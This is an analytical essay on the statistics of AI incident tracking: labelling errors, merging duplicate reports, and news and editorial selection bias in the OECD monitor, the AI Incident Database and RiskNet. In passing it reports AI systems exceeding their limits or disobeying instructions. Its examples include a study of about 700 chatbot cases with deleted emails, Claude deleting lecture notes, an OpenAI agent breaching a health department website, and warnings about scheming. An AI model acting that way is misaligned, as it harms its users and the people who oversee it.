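Pinterest has the same problem with posts that break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that when 0.1% of views go to such posts, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Missed cases distort the count of a rare category less, since a classifier that misses 10% of them can lower the count by at most 10%. The Pinterest team therefore writes its prompts to minimize false alarms while keeping recall acceptable.

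False alarms matter for the OECD monitor because it keeps only a small share of the events it analyses. According to the OECD, its software analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps 10 to 30 (1% to 3%). If it had RiskNet's false-alarm rate, it would add almost nine spurious entries a day. The true number is probably lower, because the second check, on the individual articles, should remove some of them. But the OECD's description of its method gives no precision or recall figures, so users cannot calculate the number themselves.

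### Why error rates may not carry over to rare categories

The rare-category example uses error rates from a much broader category, all event-level reports of AI risk, so its specificity could be too low. Most AI news is about products, share prices and regulation, and a classifier that looks for robot injuries will seldom flag an article about share prices. If it wrongly flagged only one article in 10,000, a category with a true share of 0.1% would be measured at 0.09%, and about 12% of the flags would be false.

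Models probably also label rare categories less accurately because they have fewer examples to learn from, and RiskNet's scores suggest that this matters. On subdomains, the model's F1 is 0.58 when every label has equal weight, so that common subdomains dominate, but 0.37 when every subdomain has equal weight. On whether the failure occurred before or after deployment, the model has an accuracy of 94% but an F1 of only 0.34, as one would expect if it nearly always gave the most common answer.

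The false-alarm rate also depends on what the non-cases look like. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026) describes people reviewing possible faults in industrial machines. In a blind test on the hardest cases, their false-alarm rate was 58%, while the paper assumes 5% to 10% for groups of clear-cut cases. It therefore corrects each group separately and uses a range of error rates.

For every real case of a rare failure, such as an AI agent sabotaging its user's work, there may be dozens of articles about laboratory experiments, expert warnings and film plots. These are much easier to mistake for a real case than a report on Nvidia's earnings is. RiskNet's published totals imply that the model wrongly flagged between 1% and 4% of discussion-level articles, but less than 1% of irrelevant ones. A week full of commentary about AI risk would therefore produce extra "incidents" even if nothing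 had gone wrong.

RiskNet's error rates, measured on a test sample, may not apply even to its own full run. In the test sample, 30% of the articles concerned AI risk. In the full run, the model found AI risk in only 14.5% of the 5.35 million articles it screened. Among the keyword-filtered sources and the licensed collection of Chinese news, the share was at most about 18% wherever the paper gives the totals needed to calculate it. Either the test articles came from a part of the news that covers AI risk unusually often, or the model behaved differently in the full run. About two thirds of the event-level reports come from the licensed collection, and the paper doesn't give separate error rates for Chinese and English.

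### Merging reports of the same incident

Even with perfect labels, counting reports would not give the number of incidents, because several reports can describe the same one. To group reports by incident, RiskNet's software first finds the 150 reports most similar to each one by full text and the 150 most similar by the details that the language model extracted. A second model then judges whether each pair describes the same incident.

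The remaining step is to turn matching pairs into clusters. A permissive rule puts reports A, B and C in the same cluster if A matches B and B matches C. One false match can then join two large clusters. An article that mentions both a deepfake scandal and a robotaxi crash could link every report on the first to every report on the second. In preliminary tests, the permissive rule produced a single cluster of more than 260,000 reports, nearly as many as the final dataset contains.

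As in the earlier calculation, many matches were false because true matches are rare. Only about 4% of the 244,489 test pairs described the same incident. The model wrongly matched about 3% of the others, so half of its matches were false even though 96% of its decisions were correct.

Zhang and colleagues adopted a strict rule that a report can join a cluster only if it matches every report already there. This limits the damage from a false match, but one missed match can split an incident in two. Five reports of one incident form ten pairs, and the model identifies 82% of true pairs. If its misses were independent, it would identify all ten pairs only 14% of the time. The results were better than that suggests, but the model still produced 476 clusters from 351 incidents, an overcount of 36%.

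Dividing RiskNet's 54,386 clusters by 1.36 would leave about 40,000 incidents. That correction is risky because the test incidents came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which also supplied the training data. A news archive probably contains many more near-identical frauds than those databases do, and the software could merge them by mistake.

The software may have made the opposite error with very prominent incidents, splitting one into several, because it searched for only 150 neighbours. Zhang and colleagues chose that limit because incidents in the curated collections rarely have more than 40 to 50 reports, but hundreds of newspapers can print the same agency story. RiskNet's largest cluster has 151 reports, one more than the limit.

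Merging reports into incidents also changes how labelling errors affect recall and precision. An incident with five reports can lose one and still be in the dataset, so recall should be higher for incidents than for articles. Precision is probably lower, because a spurious incident is less likely than a real one to have several reports. If 10% of the 264,776 event-level reports are false, that is about 26,000 reports. If 10,000 of those each formed a separate incident, they would make up 18% of RiskNet's incidents.

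The AI Incident Database still relies on editors to match reports to incidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes software built to help them, using 3,805 of the database's reports on 815 incidents. The software ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a new report. The right incident was among its top three suggestions 98% of the time when it used the report's title and text, and 77% of the time when it used only the title.

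Every report in that test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the test did not measure how well the software would recognise a new incident. Counts depend on that decision because each new incident adds one to the total. Editors could save a lot of time by using the ranking as a shortlist. Without an editor or a further rule, the software would assign every report to an old incident and the count would never rise.

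The OECD monitor creates a new incident entry if none of the ten most similar existing entries fits. But it adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A fatal crash could therefore produce one entry when it happens, another when the family sues and a third after the verdict, unless the comparison matches the later reports to the first entry. Since serious incidents lead to more lawsuits and inquiries, this duplication probably inflates their share of entries.

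### What counts as one incident

Even a perfect merging program would need someone to define the unit it should count. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, describe how the AI Incident Database does this:

- An *incident* is an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system is implicated.
- An *issue* is an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. For example, researchers found that small changes to street signs can fool image classifiers, but nobody had yet exploited the weakness.
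- A *variant* is an incident that has the same causes as a known incident, produces similar harm and involves the same AI system.

The database's editors introduced variants because they expected generative AI to cause a very steep rise in incidents. A chatbot used by millions of people can make the same mistake thousands of times, and those examples are useful to engineers who want to test for it. Grouping them under one known incident keeps the catalogue readable. But the number of incidents then measures how many different failures people have found, so a system that has failed the same way 10,000 times adds as much to the count as one that has failed once.

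The AI Incident Database's boundary between incidents and issues also differs from the OECD's boundary between incidents and hazards. Paeth and colleagues give the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The database counts this as an incident because it was a near miss, but the OECD would call it a hazard because its definition of an incident requires actual harm. Comparing the two totals would therefore be misleading even if neither dataset contained errors.

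Some cases can be counted as either one incident or many. When Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, the harm lasted for years and some children went into foster care. The database has one entry for the whole scandal, though each family could be counted as a separate incident. It also has a single entry for a US investigation into more than a dozen fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. A deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, has its own entry, while other entries cover whole disinformation campaigns. Paeth and colleagues explain that the choice often depends on the available reporting, because journalists may merge many events into one story and leave out the details needed to separate them.

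The OECD monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* is a hard case for any definition because it covers an entire study of nearly 700 cases, the one by Shaffer Shane and colleagues that includes the deleted emails. The entry contains 15 news articles from 27 and 28 March 2026. The monitor's model labelled 14 of them as incidents and one as a hazard, on the grounds that the article reported no direct harm. The majority label became the label of the entry. Two of the 14 have the same Greek headline on different websites and may be copies of one text, which would then have been counted twice.

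Counting the study's 698 incidents as one entry is correct for a count of news stories, but it could make a count of failures hundreds too low. At the monitor's summer pace of 11 entries a day, 698 incidents would be about two months' worth. Adding all 698 would also be wrong, because the study includes cases in which nobody was harmed. The monitor's explanation for one article wrongly describes all 700 as real-world cases of harm.

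The 2026 study could also arguably count as zero incidents, since publishing a study is not an AI failure. The monitor treated an article in the OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) this way, labelling it "Complementary Information", a category for items that are neither incidents nor hazards. The different treatment is understandable, because that article was about possible future harm from behaviour such as scheming, whereas the 2026 study is about real use. But if the monitor had already recorded some of the study's cases from earlier news, the study's entry counts them again.

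The best solution would be to trace the study back to its individual cases, apply the definition of harm to each one and check whether it already has an entry. The AI Incident Database has at least done this for the deleted emails, which have their own incident number. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't fix this problem because it adjusts for wrong labels, and here the unit being counted is wrong even if the label is right.

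### Correcting known errors

People who favour large datasets reasonably argue that calculation can correct for wrong labels when the error rates are known and stable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this for language models that grade the output of other models. Researchers estimate the grading model's recall and specificity from a sample with human labels, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction, and report a confidence interval.

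If the error rates don't change, even the uncorrected data show the direction of a trend. The change in the observed share equals the change in the true share multiplied by (recall + specificity − 1), which is called Youden's J. For RiskNet's event-level model, J is 0.75, so a true rise of 4 percentage points would appear as a rise of 3.

The first condition, that the errors are known, is hard to meet when the category is rare. Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 women, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. The estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. Without that one false positive, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%.

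RiskNet has a larger test set, but its specificity estimate still depends on just 16 false alarms. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is roughly 0.5% to 1.4%. Suppose the model flags 1% of articles for some category, and that these error rates apply to it. The corrected share is 0.6% at the low end of the interval and falls below zero, which is impossible, at the high end. A million articles could then contain anywhere from zero to about 6,000 true cases, and a larger archive would not narrow the range.

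To estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within half its own size, people would have to label about 240,000 non-cases. Having experts read a random sample of a few hundred flagged articles would take far less work, but it would show only the model's precision, not how many cases it had missed.

When correcting a share for labelling errors gives a negative number, researchers usually replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a language model that judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set, so any observed share below 3.2% is corrected to zero. For a rare kind of AI failure, a corrected share of zero would mean only that the method could not distinguish real cases from false alarms.

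A classifier that flags nothing is even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked the work of transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true defect rate. If such a checker flags 10% of cases, the paper calculates a true rate between 29% and 56%, but presents this as an order of magnitude, partly because it measured recall on defect patterns and not on individual conversation turns. Users of RiskNet would face a similar mismatch if they applied its article-level error rates to a count of incidents.

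The other condition is that the error rates stay the same over time. For example, RiskNet's false-alarm rate might rise from 0.9% to 1.5% from one year to the next because newspapers print more commentary about AI risk, while a category's true share stays at 0.5%. A researcher who corrected both years with the first year's error rates would wrongly conclude that the category had grown from 0.5% to 1.3% of articles.

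Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind when language models graded the answers of two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In mathematics, one of the graders had almost the same J for both models, 0.64 and 0.67. In biology, its J was 0.18 for Gemma's answers but 0.53 for Qwen's. When error rates differ this much, correcting both models' scores with the same set of rates can reverse the result, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons it made the better model appear worse with high confidence. His simulations also show that such a correction can be less accurate than no correction.

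Anyone comparing AI incident counts across countries, languages or periods can mistake differences in labelling errors for differences in the number of incidents. The OECD monitor used traditional machine learning until November 2024 and has used language models since. Until the OECD finishes relabelling the older entries, a chart that spans that date could show a jump caused by the change of method. Even when the method stays the same, error rates can shift as the news changes, so they need regular checks.

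At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues draw a random sample of posts every day, with known selection probabilities, and have a language model label it. Humans then label a random part of the same sample, so the measured error rates apply to the same day and the same mix of posts. The team applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. By that rule, RiskNet's event-level count needs correcting, since its false-alarm rate of 0.89% is 11% of the 8.2% it flags.

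False alarms push the figures for rare categories upwards, so Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest treat a sudden rise as suspect. They rerun the labelling on the same posts and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting that anything has changed. They also note that a larger sample doesn't make the result more convincing when poor labels are the main problem. Because recall differed by more than ten percentage points between language models, they try to keep using one version of the same model.

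A corrected count doesn't identify the true cases. In the example of a million articles, the correction can recover the true total of 1,000, but more than nine in ten of the 9,600 flagged articles are still false alarms. Anyone who uses the flagged articles to calculate average harm or look for causes will mostly be studying false alarms.

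## Which failures reach each kind of dataset

Correct labels and careful merging improve a dataset only for the failures that somebody collected. Most AI failures are probably never collected, because several filters remove them first. Most of these filters affect both curated and scraped datasets, since both draw heavily on the news.

### Whether anyone notices

Both kinds of dataset are more likely to include failures that the people affected can notice. In November 2026, for example, the OECD monitor recorded that Anthropic's Claude had deleted a year's worth of a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit, though he later got them back. Bias in a mortgage algorithm is almost impossible for a rejected applicant to notice, because they see only their own refusal and the bias would show only in a comparison of many applicants.

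Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified by hand 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. In all but one of the cases where a model's invented facts harmed people's rights, someone had presented the inventions in court. This suggests that whether such a failure gets recorded depends heavily on whether somebody checks the output. The opposing side in a court case has a reason to look up every citation, while an invented figure in an office report may go unchecked.

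Both databases define an incident as a single event, so Li and colleagues expect them to miss harms that build up over months or years, such as the loss of critical thinking. Only 3 of the 499 incidents involved the resources that AI consumes, but this count is almost no evidence of how much environmental damage AI does. People also hide some uses of AI, especially at work or university, so these uses may be common but rare in the data.

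### Whether it makes the news

Newspapers print only the failures they consider newsworthy. This filter also affects both kinds of dataset, since editors of curated collections read the news too. Agarwal and Nene list the eight outlets that had supplied the most reports to the AI Incident Database by May 2024, led by the *Guardian*. These outlets account for 632 reports, nearly a fifth of the total.

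The subjects that journalists cover change over time. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, grouped the database's reports by the similarity of their text. Robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then fell sharply while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a shift in journalists' focus. Robots may also have become safer, but we can't tell from the reports how much each explanation contributed. The fall in reports of AI discrimination and misinformation that Booth describes for 2025 could likewise reflect fewer failures or a change in what journalists cover.

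In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that deepfake scams remain prominent in its intake because they remain prominent in news reporting.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what newspapers choose to cover. The researchers searched GDELT, a large index of world news, for English-language articles about AI published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The search returned 921,057 links. Removing press-release sites and aggregators left 178,172, of which they could download 31,252. A language model found negative effects of AI in 12,385 of these articles and sorted the effects into the seven risk domains of the MIT taxonomy. On a sample of 300 effects the researchers had labelled, the model's F1 was 0.90.

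American outlets all cover the same country, so if one group writes far more about a risk than another, the difference is unlikely to come from the underlying failures. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from outlets rated as right-biased, 24.9% of those from left-biased outlets, and about 20% of American articles overall. Misuse by malicious actors appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 36.2% of those from left-biased outlets. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of articles from right-biased outlets and 40.2% of those from outlets just right of centre.

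The outlets also reported different events within the same category. Right-biased outlets reported that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-biased outlets reported that police had arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after a false facial recognition match. Both are cases of discrimination in the taxonomy, so they would count equally in a total for that category.

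The effect on overall shares is smaller than these contrasts suggest. Right-biased outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles. If they had supplied 20%, the share covering discrimination would have risen from about 20% to 23%. A dataset's choice of outlets affects these shares, but only a very lopsided choice would reverse the order of the main categories.

### Language and country

Countries differed from one another about as much as American outlets did. For three of the risk domains, the table gives the percentage of each country's articles that covered each domain. An article can cover more than one.

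| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious actors and misuse | Discrimination and toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

For each domain, Allaham and colleagues compared the number of articles in each country with the number expected if country made no difference. The gaps were larger than chance would readily explain in six of the seven domains, the exception being privacy and security. The test assumes that articles are independent, but newspapers often cover the same event or print the same agency story, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the published significance levels imply.

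A larger problem is that the test can't show what causes the gaps. AI may do more economic harm in South Africa, or South African editors may care more about inequality. The articles also include warnings and predictions, so counting them measures concern as well as failure. The study covers only the English-language press, which in India, Israel and South Africa is only part of the press and has its own readers.

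Curated collections lean heavily towards the United States. Agarwal and Nene found that 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents were American, followed by the United Kingdom with 6.5% and China with 5.9%. Automated collection can cover a wider range of countries. Three of the latest seventeen entries on the OECD monitor's front page in November 2026 were American, and the rest included cases from Serbia, Bulgaria, Türkiye and Norway. Seventeen entries are too few for a precise share, and the two collections cover different years, but the contrast is large. The scraped dataset has an advantage here because software, unlike an editor, can read dozens of languages every day.

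Software has trouble with paywalls, however. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they wanted, partly because of dead links and partly because publishers had blocked access. A person with a subscription can read the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which are among the AI Incident Database's main sources.

### Prominent companies

Tesla and Facebook each deployed the AI in 6% of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene. Google deployed it in 4%, Amazon and OpenAI in 3% each, and the robotaxi company Cruise in 2%. Together, these six companies account for almost a quarter of the incidents. The deployer was unknown in another 4%.

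These incident counts are not a ranking of risk. Tesla had 39 incidents and Cruise had 12, but Tesla had sold millions of cars, while Cruise had run only hundreds. Facebook's 36 incidents come from a service with billions of users. Large companies cause more failures because more people use their products, and each failure is also more likely to be reported because readers know the company. Separating these two effects would require usage figures.

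Before November 2024, the OECD monitor's software looked for a sentence with two named entities and judged whether it described an AI incident involving both, according to the OECD's note *Event Registry data*. One example names Tesla, its Autopilot system and a 22-year-old killed in a crash. An article that blamed "a computer system at the benefits office" might never name the system or its maker, and the program would then have had no pair to judge.

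### Submitters and editors

This filter is specific to curated collections, but it also affects any automated dataset built on them, such as the MIT tracker. Anyone may submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, but few people do. According to Agarwal and Nene, four named people had submitted 49% of all incidents by May 2024. Atherton, the editor, had submitted 149 incidents, and an annotator from CSET had submitted 49. AIAAIC, the other curated collection, is listed as submitting 25, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if each had found its cases independently.

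Agarwal and Nene suspect that the political leanings, gender and nationality of submitters and reviewers shape the data, but they don't test this. A small group that searched systematically could in principle do better than a crowd, but with a small group the count depends on how much time its members have. Chen and colleagues report that the database took in fewer reports in 2022, which they attribute to limits on data collection rather than a true decline in incidents. They add that one can't extrapolate the total number of incidents from the database.

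That dip matters for the growth of 50% a year that Booth reported, because the growth is measured from 2022. Growth at that rate for two years multiplies the count by 2.25. If the editors had missed a third of what they would normally have collected in 2022, and never added it later, the true multiple would be 1.5, or about 22% a year. Booth's eightfold rise in malicious use is also measured from 2022.

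### Search keywords

Most scraping software uses keywords to select what it collects. The OECD monitor starts with events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition", and its language models process only those events. Allaham and colleagues built their list of 40 keywords from frequent phrases in *New York Times* articles and in reports from the AI Incident Database. Their large collection therefore depends on the vocabulary of one American newspaper and one curated dataset, and may miss failures that people describe in other words.

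Keywords can also filter curated data when a researcher searches it. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) found 600 incidents that affected workers in the OECD monitor and 57 in the AI Incident Database. The two searches differed in almost every respect, so these counts don't show that the automated dataset catches ten times as much.

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
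|---|---|---|
| Place | United States | Worldwide |
| Period | January 2023 to 1 August 2024 | All 721 incidents up to 1 August 2024 |
| Method | The monitor's automatic "workers" tag | Seven search terms, then a decision by hand |
| Harm that has not yet happened | Yes, 35% of the incidents | No |
| Labour-related incidents | 600 | 57 |
| News reports on them | 6,744 | 533 |

Without the future threats, the OECD monitor has about 390 incidents, seven times as many as the AI Incident Database. But the gap could be wider if both counts covered the same places and years, because the AI Incident Database count covers the whole world and more years.

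But the monitor's tag is not very accurate. The OECD reports a precision of 69% and a recall of 66% for its labels of who was harmed. If both figures held for workers, about 186 of the 600 incidents would be wrongly tagged and slightly more would be missing, so the total would still be about right. The tag also covers people who build AI systems, whereas Ledford excluded hiring, firing and leadership changes at AI companies from the other set.

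The manual search had a different weakness. It probably missed many labour incidents that only one or two journalists had covered. Its seven terms, such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death", matched 127 incidents, and Ledford judged 57 of them to be about labour. Fewer than a third of the news reports on those 57 incidents contained any of the terms, so an incident with many reports was more likely to match than an incident with one or two. Consistent with this, the 57 incidents averaged 9.4 reports each, compared with 4.9 across the whole database.

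Both trackers also reflect what the news covers. Ledford warns that the OECD monitor probably overrepresents entertainment, because the Hollywood strikes received heavy coverage regardless of how exposed the industry's workers were to AI. He concludes that neither tracker is detailed or reliable enough to guide policy on protecting workers. For estimating frequency, the comparison mainly shows that definitions and search methods can make counts differ tenfold, but not which count is closer to the truth.

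### What developers disclose

Developers and companies that deploy AI know about failures that outsiders haven't seen. Li and colleagues expect public databases to underreport problems in design and development, such as badly cleaned training data or faulty safeguards, because companies have little incentive or obligation to publish them. Their counts are consistent with this. Of the 499 incidents, 198 involved malicious use, which leaves victims who can complain, and only 13 involved a failure of safety guardrails. But the guardrail count would also be low if guardrails seldom failed, so these counts can't confirm underreporting.

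Failures described only in internal reports are missing from curated and scraped datasets alike, since neither an editor nor a program can read those reports. This gap may be largest in industries that don't serve consumers directly. Agarwal and Nene think telecoms and electricity supply are underrepresented, although they accept that AI incidents may also be less frequent there.

Confidential reporting would help companies learn from one another but might not add to the public datasets. According to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the American non-profit MITRE opened a site in April 2025 where companies can confidentially report voice cloning, tampering with models and other attacks. Mandatory reporting, which Australia's government promised after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website, could capture failures that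 companies would otherwise keep to themselves.

### What the OECD trend shows

Incidents and hazards in the OECD monitor rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, while their share of AI-related news events stayed about level. The Anti-Corruption Report gives a similar figure for 2025, about 330 a month. The monitor was still adding entries at that rate in the summer of 2026, before the jump in the autumn.

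A 3.5-fold increase in incidents would show that AI news had become worse only if incidents had also grown as a share of that news. With a level share, news of AI failures has grown only as fast as AI news overall. The OECD reports that the share has even fallen.

The risk can change even if the share stays level. The number of recorded incidents is the number of failures multiplied by the chance that a failure gets into the monitor, and that chance may have changed. Suppose people used AI five times as much in 2025 as in 2022, and recorded incidents rose 3.5-fold. If newspapers covered routine failures less and the chance halved, true failures rose sevenfold, and failures per use rose by 40%. If newspapers covered failures more and the chance doubled, true failures rose by three quarters, and failures per use fell by 65%.

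Labelling errors could also keep the share flat, because false alarms rise in proportion to the amount of AI news. If most entries were false alarms, the share would stay flat however the number of real failures changed.

Trends within the monitor need similar care. The OECD's paper on media trends sorts its 14 themes by whether their share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining, so a theme can be classed as declining even while its incidents increase. A theme that made up 10% of entries in 2022 and had doubled in number by 2025 would have fallen below 6%, because the total grew faster.

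### The change of method in November 2024

The OECD monitor also switched from traditional machine learning to language models during the period when the figure rose from 92 to 324. Unless the OECD had already relabelled the older entries, the comparison is partly between the two methods.

Some of the differences should have made the earlier counts too high. Event Registry then defined AI very broadly, including simple statistical credit scores and any decision step handed to an algorithm. Its definition of an incident included deviations from expected performance that might compromise safety or fairness, while the current definition requires harm or a plausible route to it.

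The older classifier also raised false alarms. The OECD tested it on 245 sentences that described AI incidents and 94 that didn't, and reports 89% precision and 90% recall, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94, or 29%. The developers had chosen those 94 sentences because they resembled incidents, so the rate on ordinary news would have been much lower. But ordinary news contains far more sentences that aren't about incidents, and the test doesn't show how precise the classifier would have been on it.

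Other differences should have made the earlier counts too low. According to the old note, the earlier system processed English articles, while the current monitor includes stories from Greek and other foreign-language sites. The earlier system also needed both named entities to appear in the same sentence. The current models read whole articles, so they can recognise a failure described over several paragraphs.

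When the OECD relabels its older entries, it will remove those that don't meet the new definition. But if it relabels only events already in the monitor, it can't add those that the old program wrongly rejected. The early years would then be undercounted, which would make the growth since 2022 look steeper than it was.

A change of method can hide a trend as well as create one. If the language models accept twice as many of the same events as the old program did, a share that stayed level from 2022 to 2025 would mean that the underlying share had halved. Comparing both methods' results on the same few months of news would show whether this happened. Without that comparison, the safest comparisons are between months after November 2024, and even those depend on the OECD keeping its models and instructions the same.

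### Why expert labels do not repair selection

Li and colleagues warn that their dataset of 499 incidents is probably unrepresentative in both scope and frequency, although they labelled it about as carefully as a small team can. Two researchers trained on a tenth of the cases, classified the rest independently and resolved every disagreement through discussion. The team left out the OECD monitor because its entries aren't manually reviewed and it defines incidents more broadly.

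The expert labels describe only the incidents that reached the databases. Malicious use accounts for 40% of the labeled cases, many of them deepfakes. If malicious use were twice as likely to reach the databases as other failures, its true share would be about 25%. If it were five times as likely, the true share would be about 12%. Adding a third researcher to label the cases, or even labeling them perfectly, would leave the figure at 40%. The later section on how many expert labels outweigh a large biased dataset gives a formula for the size of this error.

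A failure enters a curated collection built from news only if a newspaper prints the story and a submitter or editor then chooses it. Suppose a deepfake scam is four times as likely to make the news as a wrongful refusal of benefits. If editors are also twice as likely to add a published deepfake story, the scam is eight times as likely to be in the collection. A scraper that treated both stories alike would keep the ratio at four.

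Editors can also offset the bias in news coverage. If they searched for benefit cases and became twice as likely to add those, the ratio would fall to two, and the curated collection would be less biased than the scraped one. Atherton attempts something like this by searching local newspapers. But nobody has measured these ratios, so a user can't tell whether a given editor has reduced the bias or increased it.

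Users can check some of the editors' influence. The AI Incident Database publishes submitters' names, so anyone can remove one person's cases and see how much a category's share changes. AIAAIC doesn't publish them. Users can't test the effect of news coverage this way in either collection, because both lack the failures that no journalist covered.

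## How many expert labels outweigh a large biased dataset

A few hundred expert labels can give a better estimate than a million automatic ones, because more data reduces random error but leaves bias where it was. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The experts' labels are less biased than the program's.
2. The cases they label are a random sample of the population of interest.
3. The large dataset's bias does not shrink as the dataset grows.
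4. The quantity wanted is a level, such as the share of incidents that involve fraud, rather than a trend.

When all four are true, the number of labels needed is easy to calculate and often surprisingly small. But no existing collection of AI incidents is a random sample of AI failures, so the argument doesn't support the curated datasets people usually have in mind.

The bias in scraped data usually stays about the same as the dataset grows. A program that misses a quarter of the incidents in one million articles will miss about a quarter in ten million, and adding more newspapers of the same kind won't reveal failures that newspapers ignore. The bias does change if the new data come from very different sources, or if the dataset comes close to covering everything.

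### The break-even size

A random sample of n correctly labelled cases has no bias, so its average squared error is just its variance, p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share. A very large dataset has almost no variance, so its squared error is simply b², where b is its bias. The two are equal when

n = p(1 − p) / b².

With more labels than that, the small sample is the better bet. RiskNet's model flagged 8.15% of its test articles as describing a specific incident, when the true share was 9.65%, so its bias was 1.5 percentage points. The break-even size is

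0.0965 × 0.9035 / 0.015² ≈ 390.

Someone with correct labels for 390 randomly chosen articles can therefore expect to do as well as the model, whether it processes a million articles or a billion.

At the break-even point, both estimates have a typical error of 1.5 points, but the small sample's error varies by chance. Its estimate will be closer to the truth than the model's about 68% of the time. Being closer 95% of the time requires nearly four times as many labels, about 1,490.

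Because the formula squares the bias, doubling the bias cuts the break-even size to a quarter. In the earlier fraud example, where the scraped data gave a share of 33% instead of 20%, nine random cases would match the accuracy of 10,000 scraped ones. But nine cases also have a typical error of 13 points, so an estimate can be more accurate than the large dataset's and still be too inaccurate to use.

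The bias also depends on how common the category is. The table applies the error rates of RiskNet's event-level model to categories of different sizes, assuming the rates stay the same.

| True share of articles | Bias of the automatic share | Labels needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4.1 points | 97 |
| 9.65% | −1.5 points | 390 |
| 5% | −0.35 points | 3,900 |
| 1% | +0.64 points | 240 |
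| 0.1% | +0.86 points | 13 |

When the true share is about 3.6%, the model's misses and false alarms cancel out, and no practical number of expert labels would do better than the large dataset.

The bottom row makes the small sample look much better than it is. If a category makes up one article in a thousand, thirteen random articles will almost always include no case of it, so the experts will report a share of zero. That is wrong by only 0.1 percentage points, whereas the model is wrong by 0.86. But the experts could have reported zero without reading any articles, so for rare categories an estimate can have a smaller average error and still provide no information.

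### When the experts are biased too

The calculation so far assumes that the experts make no systematic mistakes. If their labels overstate or understate the share by e on average, their squared error becomes p(1 − p)/n + e², and the break-even size rises to approximately

n = p(1 − p) / (b² − e²).

In the RiskNet example, an expert bias of half a point raises the number of labels needed from 390 to about 440. A bias of 1 point raises it to 700, and a bias of 1.4 points raises it to 3,000. If the experts' bias is 1.5 points or more, no number of labels is enough, because the experts' estimate would converge on a figure at least as wrong as the model's.

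An expert bias of 1 point is not large, since it means that false alarms and misses differ by ten in 1,000 articles. Adding annotators helps if some are strict and others lenient, but not if they all follow a rule that pushes labels in one direction. CSET's annotators, for example, may record discrimination only on clear evidence. That rule is sensible for a public database, but it will tend to make the share of discrimination too low however many people apply it.

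The 1.5 points used in the RiskNet figure are also the distance between the model and the annotators, not between the model and the truth. If the true share is below 8.9%, the midpoint between their two estimates, the model is closer to the truth than the annotators are, and extra labels can't change the result. This could happen if the annotators accepted some articles that were too vague. If the true share is 10.5%, the model is off by 2.35 points and the annotators by only 0.85, and the break-even size drops to about 200. The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.74, so errors of this size are possible in either direction.

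### Meng's identity

Bias from selection follows a separate piece of arithmetic. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, took up a question that other statisticians had posed: is it better to trust a 1% survey with a 60% response rate, or an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population but was never a random sample? His answer starts from an identity for the error of any dataset's average:

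error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population in the dataset, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and being in the dataset. This correlation is positive if cases with higher values are more likely to be included.

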